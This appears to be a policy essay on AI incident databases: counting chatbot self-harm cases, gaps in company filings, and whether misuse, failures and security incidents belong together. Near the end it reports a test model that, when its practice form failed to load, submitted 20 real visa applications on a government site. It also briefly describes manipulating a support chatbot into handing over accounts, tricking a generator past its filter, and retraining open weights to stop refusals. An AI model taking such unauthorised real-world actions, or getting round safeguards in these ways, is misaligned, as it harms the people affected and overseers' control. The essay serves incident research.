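AIM includes such studies. One entry, the OECD's *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026), covers a study in *Nature* that used dummy accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The accounts revealed a partisan pattern in TikTok's recommendations, but they had no real users for the videos to harm.

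### Counting records and counting harm

Mengesha and colleagues show how much the unit of counting matters. They studied how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching records and to estimate how many harms each record represented. They also searched AIM and used other sources to estimate the true number of such conversations.

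| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those records represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and summaries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The two AIID records for 2024 each described one suicide. Of the 12 for 2025, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three summarised many cases. Two of those summaries account for nearly all of the increase in harms. One reported OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Depending on which row is used, harm rose sixfold, several-thousandfold or by two thirds.

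Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system (its "exposure") and how often each use causes harm. A rising count might mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. To separate these factors, they begin with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" In the chatbot case, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicide or self-harm, the risk event is a harmful response, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

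Mengesha and colleagues then estimate harm and exposure separately. Conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to about a third, but the total harm grew because many more people used the chatbots. They call this pattern "mitigating" and give it a probability of 59%. They assign most of the remaining probability to the data being unable to support any classification.

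These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every major chatbot. The rates of harmful responses also come from OpenAI, which measured them on conversations it considered challenging, so they probably overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations. The apparent improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of its own newer models. A company with many teenage users, such as Character.AI, might have a very different record. Still, readers can see these assumptions in the method, which they couldn't do with only a count of 2 and 12 records.

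### What company filings leave out

Company disclosures might reveal harms that incident databases miss. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They sorted their 9,001 incidents into 24 types of risk and compared them with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the event.

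The filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but of only 2% of "social system harms", a category for disinformation and surveillance, damage to public information, and concentration of power. For example, in the same month, Alphabet's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the risk type of the first incident but not that of the second.

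The size of this gap depends on how broad the risk categories are. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social system harms absent from filings fell from 98% to 58%, because a general warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. But these harms were still absent more often than system failures, whose share stayed at 33%. The researchers suggest that a harm to everyone rarely gives any one person grounds to sue, so it costs the company little. This is plausible, but they did not measure what the incidents cost.

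They also coded where each harm arises: in the system's own behaviour, in people's interaction with it, or in its "systemic" effects on society. They classed a harm as systemic if it exists only in aggregate, and 315 of the matched incidents (about 17%) were systemic. The share may differ across all 9,001 incidents, because the matched ones all involve listed companies and include far less misuse than the full set. Filings omitted 60% of the systemic incidents and 44% of those that arose in the system's behaviour, so the type of harm seems to matter more than where it arises.

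The systemic label is also less reliable than the label for risk type. Two language models independently coded a sample of the incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but only 0.73 to 0.80 on where the harm arises. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes, which would count as agreement.

### Does diffuse harm belong in an event database?

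Diffuse harm arguably doesn't fit in an incident record, which needs a date, an affected party and a causal link, because it often has none of these in a clear form. If editors record it anyway, a study of millions of recommendations counts as one incident, the same as minor damage to one car. Mengesha and colleagues favour incident monitoring but accept that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for individual reports. They recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems for these harms, and for harms common enough to show up in the whole population.

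The argument for including such harm is that it would otherwise stay invisible. Slow and diffuse harm is already the least likely to reach a database, because someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, document it and report it before an editor sees it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. A survey would not help much either, because nobody would know to ask about it.

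The AIID's issue tier is a reasonable compromise, since it can hold a study of a pattern without recording it as a single event. But the label "issue" suits a danger that has not yet caused harm better than a harm that has already reached millions of people in small amounts. The label could also lead researchers to overlook the record. If they leave out the AIID's issues, as Allmendinger and colleagues left out AIM's hazards, a well-documented pattern of discrimination could be missing from the statistics because nobody had traced it to individual decisions.

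## Should deliberate misuse be counted together with failures?

Deliberate misuse of AI usually reaches an incident database as a clear event, which diffuse harm seldom does. If a fraudster empties a pensioner's account using a deepfake (a fake video or voice recording made with AI), there is a date, a victim and often a news story. It is less clear that this case belongs in the same database as one where a self-driving car runs a red light, because the deepfake software may have worked as its makers intended.

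The AIID has included both deliberate misuse and failures from the start. McGregor, who founded the database, began with a spreadsheet in 2018 and chose to call its entries "incidents". McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop in May, explained why. McGregor rejected "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because they leave out intended harm, "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" because they don't describe events, and "catastrophes", "misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" because each is too specific.

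In a 2021 report, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, used the narrower term "AI accidents". According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, this term is less popular and nominally excludes harm caused on purpose. A database of such accidents would include the car but not the deepfake. CSET's taxonomy for the AIID was broader, since it had a field for intent.

### Misuse, failure and security

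Using "incident" to cover both misuse and failures makes causes harder to classify. Annotators who use the GMF taxonomy look for the technical reason a system went wrong, but Paeth and colleagues point out that some incidents have none. Their example is a record of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in Turkey's 2023 presidential election. A generator that produces a convincing likeness of a politician has worked as intended, so an annotator would have to invent a fault or leave the field empty. Some harms to society as a whole also involve no technical failure.

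Paeth and colleagues answer that a taxonomy need not apply to every incident in a broad database. This is sensible, since a list of engine faults isn't meant to explain a hijacking. But it means that when an incident has no GMF labels, users can't tell whether annotators found it out of scope or never reviewed it.

The AIID's 2026 guide offers editors three ways of looking at an incident, which Atherton and McGregor call lenses.

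- Misuse: a person or organisation intentionally uses AI to cause or assist harm. A deepfake scam qualifies even if the generator functioned as designed.
- Failure: a system does something harmful that is contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations. One of the guide's model titles concerns the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. The firm presumably wanted an accurate motion.
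- Security: an attacker exploits a weakness in an AI system or in the permissions it has. For example, someone manipulates a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of another person's account.

More than one lens can apply to an incident. All three apply to the support chatbot, because the attacker meant to cause harm, the chatbot acted contrary to its task, and its authority over accounts was an exploitable weakness. McGregor's NIST slides classify Tay, Microsoft's racist chatbot, under security, although calling it a failure would be just as natural.

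Other incidents don't clearly fit any lens. When the Dutch tax authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, it may have done what its designers wanted, and no outsider attacked it. The case counts as a failure only if one thinks it reasonable to expect a public authority's software not to discriminate. The guide doesn't require a decision on this before a case is admitted, because its default is to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced".

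Counting misuse together with failures also affects who appears responsible. The guide lists attackers and campaign operators among the typical "deployers" of a system, alongside employers and government agencies. Allmendinger and colleagues mention an incident in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, and the AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. The researchers therefore identified the responsible companies themselves instead of relying on the database's labels. A ranking of deployers by number of incidents that uses those labels will mix criminals with the companies they targeted.

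### When is misuse a security incident?

In the NIST talk, McGregor proposed classifying some misuse as security incidents. If someone gets a model to serve a request that the company hosting it doesn't want it to serve, that would be a security incident, because the person has attacked a safeguard, much like a password check.

Suppose a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate. The test gives different results depending on the tool.

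| How the pupil made the image | Security incident under McGregor's test? |
|---|---|
| By tricking a hosted generator that normally refuses | Yes |
| With a hosted app that offers to undress people in photos | No, the app accepts such requests |
| With a downloaded model on the pupil's own computer | No, nobody hosts the model |

The first result is useful because the host can act on it by looking up the request, repairing the filter and closing the account. None of this works for a model with downloadable weights. Its developer doesn't see the requests and can't recall the copies, and users can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. One could call that retraining an attack on the model's safeguards, but the pupil would be attacking a copy that nobody else operates.

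The second result is more awkward because an app that refuses nothing can have no security incidents of this kind, so a company could improve its record by dropping its rules. The classmate suffers the same harm in all three cases. The test therefore seems to work well for deciding which misuse a security team should handle, but poorly for deciding which misuse a public database should include. It would also be hard to apply to press reports, which often omit what software someone used to make a deepfake.

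### The case for one collection

The simplest argument for recording misuse and failures together is that the harm to victims can be the same. A person who loses their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice is no better off than one who loses them to a faulty trading program, and a database that aims to show how AI harms people would be misleading if it left out either kind of case.

Intent is also often unknown. A false video of a candidate might come from a hostile government, a supporter of the other side or someone who thought it was funny, and the people who spread it may believe it is real. If editors had to establish intent before choosing a database, they would have to guess or leave many cases out. In a shared collection, they can record the event now and change the label later. This also matters for cases like Tay, where the developer and users may blame each other.

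People can also learn about failures from some cases of deliberate misuse. A bank that finds out how fraudsters defeat its voice recognition learns something about how reliable the technology is. If an editor filed the case only under crime, it would be hidden from the engineers who build such systems.

### The case for separate counts

Deliberate misuse and failures mostly have different causes and remedies. Developers can reduce failures with better data and testing. To reduce deepfake fraud, a bank might delay unusual transfers, a platform might remove scam advertisements, and the police might arrest someone. Different people also find out about the events. Engineers and users notice failures, victims and investigators come across fraud, and security researchers find attacks.

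*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between safety and security reporting. Safety means protecting people from an AI system, while security means protecting the system from malicious people. In conventional security, the harmed party is the system's operator, and a security report needs more information about the attacker than a safety report does. A form designed for one will have the wrong questions for the other. For example, a scam victim can't say which weakness the attacker exploited, because there may not have been one.

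McGregor and Kathrin Grosse had already argued, in work for the OECD, that forcing the two communities to use one method creates friction. Both also co-wrote the Pustozerova paper, so the two findings are not independent, though that paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry.

Misuse could also dominate incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, equal to about a quarter of the 1,200 incidents in the whole database in October 2025. It found 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The ratio is smaller for news reports, with 1,114 for deepfakes and 565 for vehicles, because a vehicle incident attracted about twice as many reports on average.

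A quarter is not yet an overwhelming share, but deepfakes are only one form of misuse, and McGregor warns in his slides that with misuse "we are approaching an infinity". Someone who saw only the AIID's growing total might conclude that AI products had become much less reliable, even though part of the growth came from criminals whose tools worked well.

Misuse and failures also need different measures of how much a technology is used. For vehicles, Abraham and colleagues could divide incidents by the number of autonomous miles driven in California, which companies must report to the state. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used the "stars" that programmers give to projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight popular open-source projects and halved the weight of old stars every two years. This is a weak proxy, since a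 programmer who gives one star can make thousands of fakes, and people who use commercial apps leave no stars. A combined curve would have obscured that the estimated risk from vehicles rose and fell over time, while the estimated risk from deepfakes moved to a new level and stayed there.

Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, conclude that such models can't determine the level of risk by themselves and that experts should interpret them. As an example of what happens otherwise, they cite an AIID blog post which stated that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale, attributing the claim to a "study". They see this as a reason for care. McGregor's June 2026 essay on the AIID's blog lists the same coverage among the database's achievements.

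Company disclosures suggest another reason to label misuse separately, which is that different people bear the losses. In the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, most cases of fraud, scams and manipulation involved a user or third party misusing the system, for instance by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of these cases, a larger share than for system failures. The researchers attribute this to the fact that victims bear the loss and companies rarely do, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

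With reliable labels, a single database would let users count misuse, failures and attacks separately or together, but the guide presents its lenses only as optional aids. Software may be able to supply the labels. Abraham and colleagues report that a tool based on a language model has classified all 1,200 incidents under two MIT taxonomies, one of which covers whether the harm was intentional. Such labels can be no more accurate than the press reports they are based on, so many incidents would have to be labelled "unknown".

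### Should governments start with security?

McGregor (2026) recommends that governments start with a narrower scope than the AIID's. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* advises them to collect AI security incidents first, label the data explicitly as security incidents, and broaden the collection once they have the capacity.

The reason is legal liability. A person suing for damages has to show harm, so their lawyers would want to obtain a company's internal list of harms. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while some 2,000 similar suits were pending. Companies therefore prefer to keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which don't mention harm. Governments that want to collect records of harm will meet resistance from these companies. Information about security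 is easier to collect because companies and governments have shared information about software flaws for decades, and both gain when someone fixes one.

This is a persuasive explanation of why the AIID's scheme for company responses attracted so few responses. But the contrast with security is one of degree, since customers also sue over data breaches. McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That may make products safer, but it could also leave injured people with less evidence.

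Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June 2026. McGregor welcomed it as an attempt to define the full range of terms, from vulnerabilities to misuse. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would leave the definitions to companies, researchers and civil society groups convened by NIST. They would agree on definitions of nine terms, including "failures", "misuse" and "incidents", and work out how to tell security incidents from safety incidents. The text doesn't say whether misuse would count as a security incident or a safety incident.

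The bill does define a "flaw", as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw does not require malicious intent or harm, so it is closer to the AIID's "issue" than to an incident. The definition may cover some cases that McGregor's test for hosted models misses. If a downloadable model's licence forbids fake nudes and the model produces them anyway, that is arguably a flaw. If an app has no such rule, whether producing them is a flaw would depend on what counts as an "implicit" policy.

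The bill would create a national database of flaws with voluntary reporting. For incidents, NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary process and assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the programme more broadly, as one that collects "vulnerabilities, failures, and security incidents". The sponsors emphasise security, and the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* presents the bill as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them.

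The committee passed H.R. 9333 in June 2026 as part of a package of ten bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. H.R. 9333 was presumably one of them.

The main objection to starting with security is that it leaves out most of the harm the public experiences. A security register would omit the Dutch families, the people whom chatbots failed to steer away from suicide, and most victims of deepfake fraud. It might also have few entries at first. Pustozerova and colleagues note that there is a large academic literature on attacks on AI but relatively few documented cases in practice, because criminals find phishing and stolen passwords cheaper. They also say that security problems account for a significant fraction of incidents with language models and agents, so this could change.

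McGregor answers that the rest can follow later. But companies will still face the liability that makes them resist records of harm today, and a security register would not reduce it. Governments may be a better starting point because, according to McGregor's NIST slides, they use a great deal of AI themselves and so have their own interest in recording its accidents and failures. A register of failures in welfare, tax and policing systems would not depend on companies' willingness to report, though officials may be as reluctant as companies to document their mistakes.

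The White House has since treated incident reporting as a security matter too, although its move followed a failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. No attacker or malicious user was involved. After Anthropic disclosed this in October 2026, a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately. It also put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for "breaches, hacks, and other incidents". The phrase "other incidents" could cover failures like this one. But the process is for AI labs, which will seldom know that a fraudster has used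 a deepfake to rob someone.
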